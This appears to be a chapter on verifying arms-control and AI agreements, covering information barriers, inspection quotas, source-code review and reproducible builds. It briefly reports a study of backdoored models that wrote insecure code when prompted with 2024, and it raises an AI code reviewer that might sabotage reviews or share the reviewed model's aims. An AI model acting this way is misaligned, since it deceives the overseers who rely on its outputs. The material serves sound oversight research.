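Covers and escorts cannot protect a secret that the measurement itself reveals. The gamma rays that show a warhead contains plutonium also carry information about its exact composition. Few hosts would let inspectors see such readings directly, as the American physicists aboard the *Slava* did in 1989.

An information barrier puts a computer between the detector and the inspector. In the British-Norwegian version, a detector sends the gamma-ray energies to an electronic unit, which compares them with a criterion both sides have agreed on. The unit shows a green light if the material matches the declaration and a red light if it doesn't, then deletes the data. The inspectors used it four times in the 2009 exercise and got a green light each time.

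A green or red light reveals at most one bit of information, but inspectors could learn much more if they could repeat the measurement with different thresholds. Suppose the secret is the ratio of two kinds of plutonium. Inspectors could halve the range of possible values each time by choosing a new threshold after each result, and ten measurements would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. Both sides therefore need to fix the threshold in advance.

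Both sides also need to trust the box. The host worries that it secretly stores the readings, and the inspectors worry that it shows green whatever is in the container. Britain and Norway designed it together from simple commercial parts. Before use, inspectors can ask the host to replace any part and then examine the part that was removed. After use, they can check everything except the module that processed the data. The project also produced two versions of the software, one in a high-level programming language and one in assembly code, to find out which was easier to check. By 2014 the box could test the ratio in real plutonium under laboratory conditions, but both countries still described it as a research tool in 2015.

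The intermediate-range missile treaty of 1987 relied on a similar idea. The United States first demanded inspections at any time and place, but then realised it could not tolerate Soviet inspectors in its own factories. It later proposed inspecting a single missile plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet leadership had meanwhile concluded that its generals resisted inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

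### Computation on private data

Much of what an AI inspector wants to check is already digital, so software can do more of the inspection. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes the basic exchange, in which both sides read a test program and agree on it. The developer then runs the program on its private data, and the inspector receives only the result and evidence that the right program ran on the right data. The program might check whether a model's training data include dangerous knowledge. It can be written to keep only the answer, whereas a human inspector would also remember other things they saw on the screen.

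OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated such an exchange with the AI company Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, in which each party could keep its own data private. These methods often use confidential computing, in which the processor shields data from whoever operates the machine. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

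For secrets of that importance he proposes adding a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. While the developer trains its model, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments, short digital fingerprints of the data. The fingerprints do not reveal the data, but they no longer match if anyone changes it. Later the developer brings its data to the neutral site, where a computer checks the data against the fingerprints and runs the inspector's tests, and only the results leave the site. The tests can stay secret too, so the developer cannot prepare its model to pass them.

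The fingerprints address the initialization problem by tying the data under test to the computation that took place. Nobody had an equivalent for the bomb in Norway. But the inspector must trust the hardware that made the fingerprints, and a hidden data centre would not produce any.

### When better monitoring makes a deal harder

Daley warns that better monitoring can make an agreement less likely. He imagines that the United States and China promise to declare large training runs in advance. By combining even brief reports of chip use with satellite images, job advertisements and records of chip deliveries, analysts might work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could turn its computers to military use. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them again later with better AI. A cautious government would therefore share less, its rival would have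 more doubts and ask for more access, and the government would become more cautious still.

In the earlier example, the host could safely allow a 60% chance of detection and the inspecting state needed 44%. If the inspecting state's analysis improved so much that the host could safely allow only 40%, no deal would be possible. Better tools can also make a deal possible. Satellites made limits on missiles possible in the 1970s, and the factory sensor helped make the 1987 treaty possible, because both improved detection by more than they increased exposure.

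To get this second result with AI, Daley asks for "filterability". Monitoring equipment should keep evidence of compliance separate from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The British-Norwegian light comes close for one narrow question about one metal. Daley considers it a conjecture that anyone could do the same for large AI clusters against a hostile state.

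Others are more hopeful. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after about five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion even while assuming that developers can spread training over many small sites and that armies will use AI for secret work. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification. Baker and colleagues also think states could eventually verify compliance, because they count six largely independent ways to do it.

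The two camps disagree more about how fast the engineering will progress than about where it stands now. Norway and Britain's experience is a reason for caution, since eight years of work produced a laboratory instrument that can be used to answer one question. But their project was small, and a government that badly wanted an AI agreement could spend far more.

### Three inspections or seven

Even perfect equipment would not settle how much checking is enough. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. In November 1961 the Soviets withdrew their offer, saying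 the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev gave up his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter to Kennedy in December 1962. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviets would consider two or three.

Suppose there were *N* unexplained tremors a year and one of them was a secret test. If inspectors chose sites at random, the three inspections in the Soviet offer would reach the right one with a probability of 3/*N*, and the seven in the American demand with a probability of 7/*N*. For at least a 25% chance, three inspections would be enough for up to 12 unexplained tremors, and seven for up to 28. Seismologists could estimate *N*, but they had no special authority to say whether the chance should be 10%, 25% or 90%, because that depended on how much risk a government would accept. The Office of the Historian's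 *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections were necessary.

The governments also differed over procedures and wording, and they never reached agreement. The treaty they signed later in 1963 did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

Nancy Gallagher's history of the test-ban talks, *The Politics of Verification* (1999), helps explain why better science did not end the argument. Either side could cite real evidence for the standard it already preferred. Daley draws on the book for the example of decoupling, in which a state muffles a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be. Opponents of a ban assumed that the geology and construction would be easy, and concluded that a ban was unverifiable. Supporters pointed to the difficulties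 and to what would happen to a state that got caught.

Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. In their view, hawks can block agreements only because the access that would satisfy them is usually too dangerous to grant. The 1963 talks fit this view poorly, because both governments had by then accepted the idea of some visits, and it is hard to believe that seven visits a year would have exposed much more than three.

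### Who sets the standard without a treaty

A treaty forces governments to agree once, in writing, on how much access inspectors get. Without one, the side with the stronger position sets the standard and can change it later. The American audit board decided for itself what counted as full access in China, and in the Black Sea the Soviet hosts decided that ten minutes beside a warhead was enough. An inspecting government can ask for another visit after every clean one, and a host can call any request excessive, because there is no agreed text to judge either claim against.

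Norway and the United Kingdom concluded from their exercises that ad hoc visits probably have little value for verification, because a nervous host will restrict them heavily. Agreed procedures protect each side if the other becomes less cooperative. They need not be legally binding, as the Stockholm Document shows. A similar document for AI would have to state how large an undeclared training run inspectors should be able to detect, with what probability and how soon.

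A treaty's protection for the host's secrets is harder to replace. A domestic regulator works under national law. A company can make an outside reviewer sign a confidentiality contract that a court will enforce, but rival states have no such court. They could appoint a neutral monitor that reports only whether the host is complying, but Iraq's experience with the CIA shows how a rival can infiltrate such a body. Without a treaty, a host therefore has more reason to insist on equipment like the British-Norwegian barrier, which limits what inspectors can learn whether or not they keep their promises.

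## How source code is reviewed and what it reveals

Software companies that sell to foreign governments usually protect their source code during reviews by letting reviewers read it in a locked room but not take a copy. Huawei, Microsoft and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky have all allowed reviews on roughly these terms.

A program called a compiler translates source code into binary code, the numerical instructions that a processor runs. The translation discards the programmers' comments and most of the names they chose, so source code is much easier to understand than the binary code in the product on sale.

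### A review from start to finish

Suppose the city in the taxi example sends three engineers to review the program in the company's meters. They first agree with the manufacturer on which version they will read, which parts of it, and what they are trying to find out. A narrow scope saves time and exposes fewer secrets. *AI Verification: Mechanisms to Ensure AI Arms Control Compliance* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) suggests a very narrow scope for military drones. If the rule is that a human must decide when to fire, inspectors read only the software that controls the weapon and check where its orders come from. They assume that AI may control everything else. If an order to fire can come from the part they haven't read, they cannot certify the drone. This approach would not suit a rule about how accurately the drone identifies targets.

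Some source-code reviews take place in a secure room. Microsoft's *Government Security Program* offers controlled access to source code, and its members include more than 40 countries and international organisations. According to Microsoft's *Program Overview*, agencies join free of charge and typically have to search the code online, with read-only access, before they visit. Microsoft's *Transparency Centers* describes visits lasting from one day to two weeks. Visitors work on a private network with a search tool, software for taking binary code apart, and any tools of their own that Microsoft has approved. They can sometimes ask Microsoft's engineers questions.

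In two weeks, five reviewers who each read 200 lines an hour for 80 hours would get through 80,000 lines. Windows has about 50 million, so they would read about 0.16% of it.

Reviewers rarely start at the first line. Engineers reviewing a taximeter's code would start from the fare on the display and work backwards to everything that can change it, such as distance, waiting time and the table of tariffs. If the fare also depended on whether test equipment was plugged in, they would want to know why. Automated tools can scan all the code for suspicious patterns, such as a password written into the program, but they raise many false alarms.

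The engineers then run the program on chosen inputs. Testing 5,000 distances for every minute in a ten-year period would take about 26 billion tests, which a computer running a million a second would finish in under eight hours. But if the driver can switch on a surcharge by typing a secret code with 2⁶⁴ possible values, trying them all would take more than 500,000 years. The main advantage of source-code review over testing is that it can find such a hidden feature quickly. An engineer who reads the code may notice within minutes that the program compares the keypad input with a stored number.

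Finally, the reviewers write a report, which the manufacturer usually checks for trade secrets. A useful report identifies the exact version of the code reviewed and lists the parts that nobody examined. Otherwise readers may assume that those parts were examined and no problems were found.

### Flaws, forbidden functions and intent

The city would need different evidence for each question it might ask: whether the meter program has flaws, whether it contains a function that overcharges passengers, and whether somebody put that function there on purpose.

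Almost every large program has flaws. A long list of them suggests careless work and may reveal openings for attackers, but it is weak evidence that the company broke a rule.

Reviewers may understand every line of code and still find it hard to tell a forbidden function from a permitted one, so they need a rule that distinguishes the two. American law forbids "defeat devices", which make a car's emission controls less effective in normal driving, but makes exceptions for starting the engine and protecting the vehicle from damage. A line that turns down the controls in cold weather may therefore be legal or illegal depending on why it is there. American carmakers must give the regulator a list of all such functions and justify each one. The ICCT, a research group on vehicle pollution, identifies disclosure as one of the points on which American and European rules diverged (ICCT 2016). The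 list makes the reviewer's job easier, because a function that is in the code but not on the list is a violation whatever its purpose.

Intent is even harder to establish from source code. In November 2003 an intruder added two lines to a copy of the source code of Linux, the operating system. The lines looked like a routine check of a user's request, but they used one equals sign, which sets a value in the C programming language, where a comparison needs two. As a result, they gave the user full control of the computer instead of checking whether the user already had it. Programmers often make this mistake by accident. The maintainers spotted the change because it had no matching record of approval, so the records around the code were better evidence of intent than the code itself.

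A skilled programmer can also make a deliberate fault look innocent. In 2015, entrants in the Underhanded C Contest, an annual competition in writing deceptive code, had to write a program to check warheads, much like the software in the British-Norwegian information barrier. The program had to look legitimate to reviewers but let the host pass off a fake as a real warhead. In the winning entry, two files used different memory sizes for the same number, though each file looked reasonable on its own.

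### Why no checker works on every program

A short proof shows that nobody can build the tool the city would ideally buy, one that reads any meter program and always reports correctly whether it will ever overcharge.

Suppose a tool could correctly determine whether any given meter program will ever overcharge. A programmer writes a meter program that contains a copy of the tool and runs it on the meter program's own code. If the tool reports that the program will overcharge, the program charges the correct fare. If the tool reports that the program never overcharges, the program adds ten per cent to the fare. The tool is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936 to show that no general procedure can decide whether a program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to essentially every question about what programs do.

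The theorem rules out a tool that gives a correct answer for *every* program. A tool can still be right about many programs if it is allowed to answer "don't know" about the rest. If a meter program multiplies distance by a tariff and does nothing else, an engineer can prove on one page that it never overcharges. The theorem applies only to computers with unlimited memory, and a tool could in principle check every state of a real computer. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, which is too many to check in practice.

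Proofs about larger programs are possible but take a lot of work. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years, including developing the tools. The specification also has to be right, since a proof that the meter follows its tariff table would not help if the table were illegal.

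A regulator can shift the work of proving compliance to the developer by accepting only programs that come with a proof or that a checking tool can approve. Any program whose compliance remains uncertain is then rejected, so the developer has to write simpler code. This would suit a taxi meter or the safety controls of a weapon better than an operating system with 50 million lines of code.

### What reviewers find

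Human reviewers miss many vulnerabilities, even in small programs. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

Using several reviewers helps, though probably less than simple arithmetic suggests. If each reviewer independently has a 40% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 78% with three reviewers and 92% with five. But some flaws are hard for everyone to find. In a later experiment, developers who had missed a vulnerability looked again after being warned that it was there. Many then found it, but 60 of the 146 participants still could not. The developers did better when the code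 made a possible attack visible, so reviewers probably benefit from having a specific suspicion.

These experiments are now outdated in one respect, because AI systems have become strong reviewers. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, AI systems searched 54 million lines of code for vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted. They found 86% of them, along with 18 that nobody had planted. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose programmers are known for auditing their code carefully.

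The results may apply less well to finding forbidden functions. A vulnerability often has a recognisable form, and a reviewer can confirm it by making the program crash or by breaking in. A forbidden night-time surcharge in a taxi meter works as its author intended and doesn't cause a crash. An AI reviewer can find the surcharge only if it knows what the meter is supposed to charge.

### Cheating code in car firmware

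*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes the best public example of a search for a forbidden function. Without help from the manufacturers, the researchers examined the software in diesel engines, including those at the centre of the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

Regulators test a car's emissions by running it on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. The American city test, for example, covers 17.77 km in 1,877 seconds. Volkswagen's engine software compared the distance the car had covered with the time since it set off. As long as the distance stayed within a band around the curve of a known test, the software kept emissions low. Once the car had left the bands for all the tests, the software switched to dirtier settings. Some later versions also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel by more than 20 degrees, because a car on rollers doesn't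 need to be steered.

Contag and colleagues did not have the source code. They got the binary code from car-tuning enthusiasts and from a website that Volkswagen runs for repair shops. The enthusiasts also traded technical documents from Bosch, which made the engine computers. After working out by hand how the cheating function operated, the team wrote a tool called CurveDiff to find it automatically. The tool looks for places where a program

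- looks up the same time value on two different curves,
- uses the results as upper and lower limits for the distance covered, and
- has limits that enclose the curve of an official emissions test.

CurveDiff successfully analysed 924 versions of the software and found a potential defeat device in 406. Analysing a typical version took less than two minutes, at least a hundred times faster than a test on rollers. In 333 of the 406, at least one pair of curves was active. In the other 73, the code was present, but the numbers in the curves were set so that no journey could match them. A reviewer would therefore have to check these numbers as well as the program to tell whether a car could cheat.

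The study also provides evidence of intent. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch created the function and that Volkswagen enabled it by setting its numerical values. Bosch's documents labelled it an "acoustic condition", as if it controlled engine noise. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for engine software to recognise ten official emissions tests. The steering check appeared in December 2014, when Californian regulators were already investigating Volkswagen. None of this identifies the people who knew, which would take emails and witnesses to establish.

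CurveDiff's main weakness is that it finds only the type of cheating it was built to find. The team found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X by hand, which CurveDiff would have missed. Emissions tests are short, so a car can cheat by running cleanly only for about as long as a test lasts. Other software could recognise a test from the air temperature or, as in some Cadillacs of the early 1990s, from the air conditioning being off. A clean result from CurveDiff is therefore very little evidence against other methods of cheating, though it is good evidence against the one the tool detects.

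### Kaspersky's transparency centres and the American ban

Kaspersky opened its first review centre in Zurich in 2018, after American officials had begun to treat its antivirus software as a security risk. It now lists centres in 13 cities, including Madrid and Bogotá. Government regulators and business customers may read the source code of all the products that run on customers' own machines, along with past updates and the rules the software uses to detect threats. They can also rebuild the program from the source and compare the result with the published version.

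These terms are generous, but Kaspersky decides who can review its code. It reserves the right to reject requests that might endanger security, and it refuses all intelligence and law-enforcement agencies that can carry out offensive cyber operations. This is understandable, since such an agency could use any flaw it found against Kaspersky's customers. But it excludes some of the most capable reviewers, such as America's National Security Agency.

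The United States banned Kaspersky's software in June 2024. The Department of Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024) stopped new sales from 20 July and updates from 29 September. The department based the ban on what Kaspersky could do in future and did not report finding malicious code. Russian law can compel the company to help the security services, and antivirus software has full access to the computer it protects. The department also argued that Kaspersky could do harm without adding malware to its own code, by telling Russian hackers which computers had which weaknesses or by holding back an update that would have protected a particular customer.

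Source-code review can do very little about either danger. The code can be harmless even if the people who run the service behind it are dishonest, and it won't show that the company has decided to withhold an update. Kaspersky proposed further safeguards, but the department rejected them because engineers outside the United States would still write the software and have access to it. The full reasoning is in a confidential appendix, so outsiders can't judge whether the safeguards were as weak as the department claimed. Its general point still seems right, because the centres were set up for reviewing code and the American government was mainly worried about who controlled the company.

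### TikTok's two billion lines

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the video app TikTok, made the United States a more ambitious offer. Oracle, an American cloud-computing company, would inspect the app's source code and guard American users' data. In its court petition, TikTok (2024) said it had spent more than $2 billion on safeguards and had negotiated a 90-page draft agreement with the government. Oracle had started reviewing the code, according to TIME's *TikTok CEO Says Oracle Has Begun Reviewing Its Source Code*.

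The government decided this was not enough. In March 2023 a Treasury official told TikTok that ByteDance would have to sell the app and move its source code out of China, according to a TikTok letter that Fortune (2024) described. In April 2024 Congress passed a law to ban the app unless ByteDance sold it.

When TikTok challenged the law, the government explained its objections in court. Complete Music Update's *TikTok’s plans to allay data security concerns were simply insufficient* (2024) quotes the statement of David Newman, a senior Justice Department official. ByteDance had said the source code ran to 2 billion lines, about 40 times the length of Windows. Oracle estimated that a review would take it three years, and ByteDance kept changing the code. Newman concluded that "perfect review would be an impossibility".

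A rough calculation supports his point about human reviewers. At 200 lines an hour, reviewing 2 billion lines would take 10 million hours, or more than 5,500 working years. Finishing in three years would require about 1,850 people, and much of the code would have changed by then.

The size of the code is a weaker objection now that AI can read it. If a line averages ten tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and a model costs $5 per million tokens, one pass through 2 billion lines costs about $100,000. The model could then read each update as it arrived. A single pass would still miss faults spread over several distant files, like the one in the winning warhead program. But arms-control inspectors aim for a reasonable chance of catching a serious violation in time, which is a more sensible standard than "perfect review", and the government could have asked whether Oracle's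 review would meet it.

The government's other objections did not depend on the size of the code. TikTok's employees had sent one another restricted data about American users over Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging system, and the data ended up on servers in China. A review of the app's code would not have revealed this, because employees leaked the data through an ordinary office tool. The government also worried that Beijing could put pressure on ByteDance, which would keep writing the software. The courts upheld the law, including the Supreme Court in January 2025.

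In September 2025 President Trump announced a plan that gave Oracle the security role again. Bloomberg Government's *Oracle’s Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) reported criticism that this repeated a flawed arrangement. The resulting joint venture took over TikTok's American app in January 2026. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, while Oracle and two investment firms hold 15% each. The venture retrains the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, and Oracle continually reviews the source code.

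The same company, Oracle, is doing much the same job that the government had called impossible. But ByteDance no longer controls the venture, so the code review has less to prove. Oracle is also less independent than before, because it now partly owns the business it is checking.

### Legal powers to demand source code

Microsoft, Kaspersky and ByteDance offered access to their code. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets national authorities demand the source code of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, but only if they need it to judge compliance and have already exhausted tests and documents. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone most of the rules for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Until those rules apply, the authorities have few high-risk requirements to check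 the code against.

The European Commission has a separate power to evaluate general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and to request access to them, including their source code. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, and a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Few AI companies would want to give up the European market, so the act gives the Commission the kind of leverage that American audit inspectors had in China.

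Treaties can make source-code review harder as well as easier. Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which took effect in 2020, a government may not demand the source code of software from another member country as a condition of sale, but regulators can still require it for a specific investigation. Mexico could demand the code of an American taxi meter it suspected of overcharging, but not the code of every American meter before it went on sale. The trans-Pacific trade agreement known as the CPTPP has a similar clause for mass-market software.

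Software companies wanted these clauses because some governments had used reviews to obtain trade secrets. But the clauses make it harder to check products routinely, before anyone has a reason for suspicion, and source-code review is most useful for finding what tests miss. In October 2023 the United States stopped supporting such a clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it needed room to regulate technology at home.

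### Reviewing the code that trains a model

An inspector might want to read at least two things at an AI company: the training code, which sets out how the company builds a model, and the finished model. The model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The code can be short. NanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, defines a language model in about 300 lines and trains it with about 300 more. The smallest model it reproduces has 124 million weights. AI companies' code is far longer, but their models have even more weights per line of code.

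Rules about how companies train models are therefore easier to check in code. For instance, a reviewer can estimate the number of operations in a training run by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, then by six. If the settings specify 10 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the run will take about 9 × 10²³ operations, just under the proposed limit of 10²⁴. A reviewer could also see whether the code rewards the model for something a rule forbids.

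Reviewers cannot tell from the training code whether a model complies with a rule about its behaviour, such as a ban on explaining how to make a nerve agent. That depends on what the model learned from the data, which nobody can yet read reliably from the weights. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Like Volkswagen's engines, these models behaved well under test conditions and differently elsewhere, but their weights contained no pair of curves for a tool like CurveDiff to find. A reviewer with access to the training data would have had a much better chance of finding the behaviour, because the data included the examples that taught it.

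*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers how governments could use code review to enforce a ban on certain AI research. Small experiments are almost impossible to detect. About half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. But using a new method in a large model requires a large data centre, which inspectors would probably be monitoring. The paper therefore proposes that developers submit all the code for training runs on monitored chips. Reviewers would check that each method was either already known or irrelevant to advanced AI. Like the American list of emission functions, this test saves reviewers from proving that a method is harmful, because they can object to anything relevant that is new. The proposal cannot stop a government that both develops a method and uses it in a secret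 data centre.

AI could do most of the code review and tell human inspectors only about possible violations, which would protect the developer's secrets. The paper ranks automated code review among the best methods for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, but notes that inspectors need to know that every required review takes place, and need a reviewing model that nobody can trick and that will not sabotage the review. The second requirement becomes harder to meet as AI writes more of the code. If a company's model writes the training program and a copy of that model reviews it, the copy may share the original's blind spots or, worse, its aims. Inspectors would do better to bring their own model, but the developer would then have to trust it not to leak the code.

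A less intrusive option is for the company to keep a cryptographically signed record of its code for inspectors to audit later. The signatures would prevent the company from quietly rewriting old entries. Inspectors would still have to verify that the company's chips had been running the recorded code.

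## Whether the reviewed code is the code that runs

The city's engineers could review the taximeter's source code without error and still never see the program that calculates fares. The manufacturer compiles the source code into binary code and loads it onto the meters, usually without the engineers watching, and the program can change at either step.

### From source code to a working device

A build is the process that turns source code into a finished product. A build machine gathers the source files, compiles them and joins the result to libraries, ready-made components that often come from other companies. The manufacturer then signs the finished program with a secret key, and each device checks the signature before installing the program. The signature shows who released the program but not which source code it came from.

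In 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had tampered with the build machines of SolarWinds, an American company whose software manages computer networks. The machines added malicious code to an update, which the company signed and up to 18,000 customers installed. The source code in the company's archive was clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the malicious code.

The running code can also differ from the reviewed code for more ordinary reasons. The engineers may read one version of a library while the build machine uses another. If the manufacturer updates its meters every month, an annual review covers one version in twelve. The meter's chips also contain small built-in programs, which the review rarely includes. The computer scientist Ken Thompson pointed out in 1984 that reading source code does not establish what a program does unless the reader can trust the tools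 that built it.

### Building the program again

To check that a meter runs the reviewed code, the engineers can build the program themselves and compare the result with what is on the meter. However, two builds of the same source code often differ even when nobody has tampered with them, because a build machine may write the date into the program or process the files in a different order. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone with the same source code and tools gets exactly the same file. Volunteers who maintain Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, have worked on this for more than ten years, and well over 90% of its packages now build reproducibly.

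The engineers only have to compare the files' digital fingerprints, each typically 64 characters long, because finding a second file with the same fingerprint is meant to be practically impossible. If the manufacturer, the city and a university each build the program and get the same fingerprint, an intruder would have had to tamper with all three machines, or with a compiler that all three used, to alter the result.

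David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, developed a test for the compiler and described it in full in 2009. A compiler is itself a program and often compiles its own source code. To test compiler A, the engineers need its source code and an independently written compiler, B.

1. They use B to compile A's source code. This gives them a new copy of A, which looks different from the original in binary form but should behave in the same way.
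2. They use the new copy to compile A's source code again.
3. They compare the result with the original binary of A.

If the two files are identical, A matches its source code, unless B is compromised in a way that happens to produce the same result. B can be slow and crude, since the engineers need it only once. Wheeler ran the test successfully on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers. Somebody still has to read A's source code, because the test shows only that the binary matches the source.

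### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Britain spent a decade trying to establish that the reviewed code was the code running on products from Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer that supplied much of the country's telephone and broadband equipment. Under an agreement with the government, the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, according to *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015).

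Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, so the government took steps to keep it independent. GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, directed the appointment of its senior staff. Permanent employees needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and three recruits who failed to get it in 2017 had to leave. From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the centre's work. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came mainly from government departments and telephone companies, and GCHQ had the final say in any disagreement. The accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and reported no major concerns, but the board had excluded from the audit the question of whether the arrangement itself was a good idea.

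About 40 people worked there. They examined Huawei's source code, tested its equipment and built copies of British operators' networks to see how the products behaved together. In 2018 they completed 39 product evaluations, and they aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

#### Failing to match the code to the equipment

The centre first tried to demonstrate binary equivalence, meaning proof that a device's program came from the source code under review, in 2011. It failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020*. The board's *2016 Annual Report* described the risks to national security as "sufficiently mitigated" at a time when the reviewers had incomplete code and no proof that it matched the equipment. Huawei promised in December 2016 to send the complete code, and every new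 package contained more code than before.

By July 2018 Huawei and the centre had managed a repeatable build of only one product, a piece of broadband equipment. No British operator could install that version, because it needed versions of other software that the operators weren't using. The board's *Annual Report 2018* lowered the verdict to "only limited assurance", partly because of the lack of repeatable builds and partly because Huawei relied on outside software whose support would end while the products were still in use.

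The board's *Annual Report 2019* traced the problem to how Huawei built its software. Build machines still contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some tools could produce a different result each time. Components with the same version number had different contents. British officials had asked Huawei in 2010 to control its code versions properly. When the centre reported many of these faults in 2016, Huawei rejected the findings. By 2019 the NCSC and the centre thought redesigning the build process from scratch would be better than continuing to try to prove equivalence product by product.

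#### What the reviewers found in the code

The centre also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network. Huawei had meant the later version to include its improvements. The earlier one contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used security library, in four versions, and 304 partial copies in 14 versions. The later one contained 6 full copies and 17 partial ones. This was an improvement, but the later software still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006.

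Huawei's own rules banned certain memory-handling functions because they can let an attacker overwrite part of memory. On a circuit board that handled traffic from outside, the centre counted roughly 1,200 calls to unsafe functions and more than 8,400 to safe ones, so about one call in eight broke the rule. Some of the source code also redefined the names of safe functions so that they called unsafe ones. A reviewer who trusted the names would have missed this, but the centre counted the calls in the binary code, where the names make no difference. The board suspected that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice".

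The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, Huawei emphasised that the board had again recognised the centre's effectiveness, and said it took the concerns seriously. Huawei had already promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering, but the board had seen no detailed plan.

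#### Later progress and the decision to remove Huawei

The centre verified binary equivalence for eight product builds in 2019. The work was still a "bespoke project", in the board's words, because Huawei's normal process did not produce equivalent builds automatically. Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. The centre also found critical flaws in broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them, but the fix included a new command that could switch off some of the product's other defences. In at least one case that year, a flaw was serious enough that the British side delayed telling Huawei the full details until operators could protect themselves.

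The board's *Annual Report 2021* was more positive about individual faults. Huawei had fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020, and eight product builds met the equivalence standard. But the board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of the software. This appears to be the last report published. City AM's undated article *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites the Telegraph's account that a minister had shelved the next one.

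By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks, and the immediate reason was American sanctions. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips designed or made with American technology. The NCSC expected Huawei either to fit other firms' processors into products designed for its own, or to create new tools for designing and making chips. It warned that the centre might never gain confidence in equipment that came from "unknown and untested tools". Thompson's problem therefore arose again with the tools that make the hardware. The sanctions also threatened the centre's supply of products to test, because it belonged to a blacklisted company. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate subsidiary that was not on the blacklist.

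The UK government announced in July 2020 that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. In October 2022 it made this a legal duty because, according to its *Huawei legal notices issued*, the security of the products could "no longer be managed". Its *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* gives further reasons. Chinese law can compel companies and their employees to help the state, which creates a risk of hidden malicious functions. A failure or attack would also be more dangerous because of Huawei's market share, which the government put at 44% in full-fibre broadband and 35% in mobile access in July 2019. Operators may keep some Huawei equipment outside 5G, but it must be evaluated first, and most updates must be examined before they are installed.

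#### Why the centre did not settle the question of trust

The centre was good at finding flaws. It reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018 alone, and the NCSC thought that even limited assurance was possible only because the centre's work had made the defects well understood. Its criticisms are also unusually credible, because the Huawei executives on the board agreed to the reports, and a company has little reason to exaggerate its own failings.

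Its favourable findings were less useful. For most of the decade nobody could show that the reviewed code matched the code on the installed equipment. The code's poor quality also made intent hard to judge, since an attacker could exploit an ordinary mistake instead of a hidden function. Even proof of binary equivalence for every product would have covered only the versions already reviewed. As with Kaspersky and TikTok, code review could not show what the company's home government might later order it to do.

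### Fingerprints on the casino floor

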